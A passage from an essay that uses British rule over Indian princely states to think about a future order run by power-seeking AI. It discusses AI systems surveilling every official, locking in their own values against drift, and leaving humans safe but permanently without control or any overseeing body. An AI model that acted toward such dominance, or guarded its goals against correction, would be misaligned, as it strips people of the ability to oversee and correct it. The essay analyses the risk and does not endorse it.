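*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues, more optimistically, that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. This seems most plausible when both sides can hurt each other. The Company and Ranjit Singh's Punjab kept the peace for decades while both had strong armies, but the Company annexed the Punjab after defeating it.

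Trade also gives the dominant power a better reason to keep people than to keep their governments. That power could buy directly from workers, as the British might have dealt with Awadh's villagers instead of its talukdars. It would have more reason to keep human governments if the bargains depended on their courts. Even then, a court helps only if it can rule against the stronger side. The Nizam had a signed agreement over Berar, but when he tried to reopen it, the Viceroy decided the matter himself.

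### Few, mortal and answerable

The British in India differed from a possible AI order in three fundamental ways. First, there were too few of them to watch most of what a prince did, and this gave him much of his freedom. An AI order with enough computers could give every mayor the equivalent of a Resident, watching at all hours.

British officials were also mortal, and their careers in India were short. Viceroys usually stayed for about five years, so a family that failed with one could try the next, as Mysore's did. AI systems that kept the same goals indefinitely might never be replaced by a more sympathetic successor. Constancy could also help people, because a system that did not change could keep its own promises, whereas Canning could only try to bind later Viceroys to his. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AI systems might care about people just enough to spare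 them when doing so took almost no resources, and that this slight care could last forever if the systems prevented their own values from drifting. People would then be safe but would never recover control. If a few humans ruled by directing AI, they would still grow old and have to choose heirs, so the people under them might have some of the opportunities the princes had.

Finally, the British in India answered to Parliament. No Indian prince or peasant had voted for it, but Dhar survived because ministers and MPs in London could question and overrule a Viceroy. An AI order would have no such body above it unless people created one while they still could, and they would also need to understand what that body was supposed to check. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers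 and ruled have comparable minds. That was true in India, where Madhava Rao could match the government's advisers in legal argument and win a concession for Travancore. A minister as able as he was might not see the weaknesses in a case made by systems that reasoned far better than any person.
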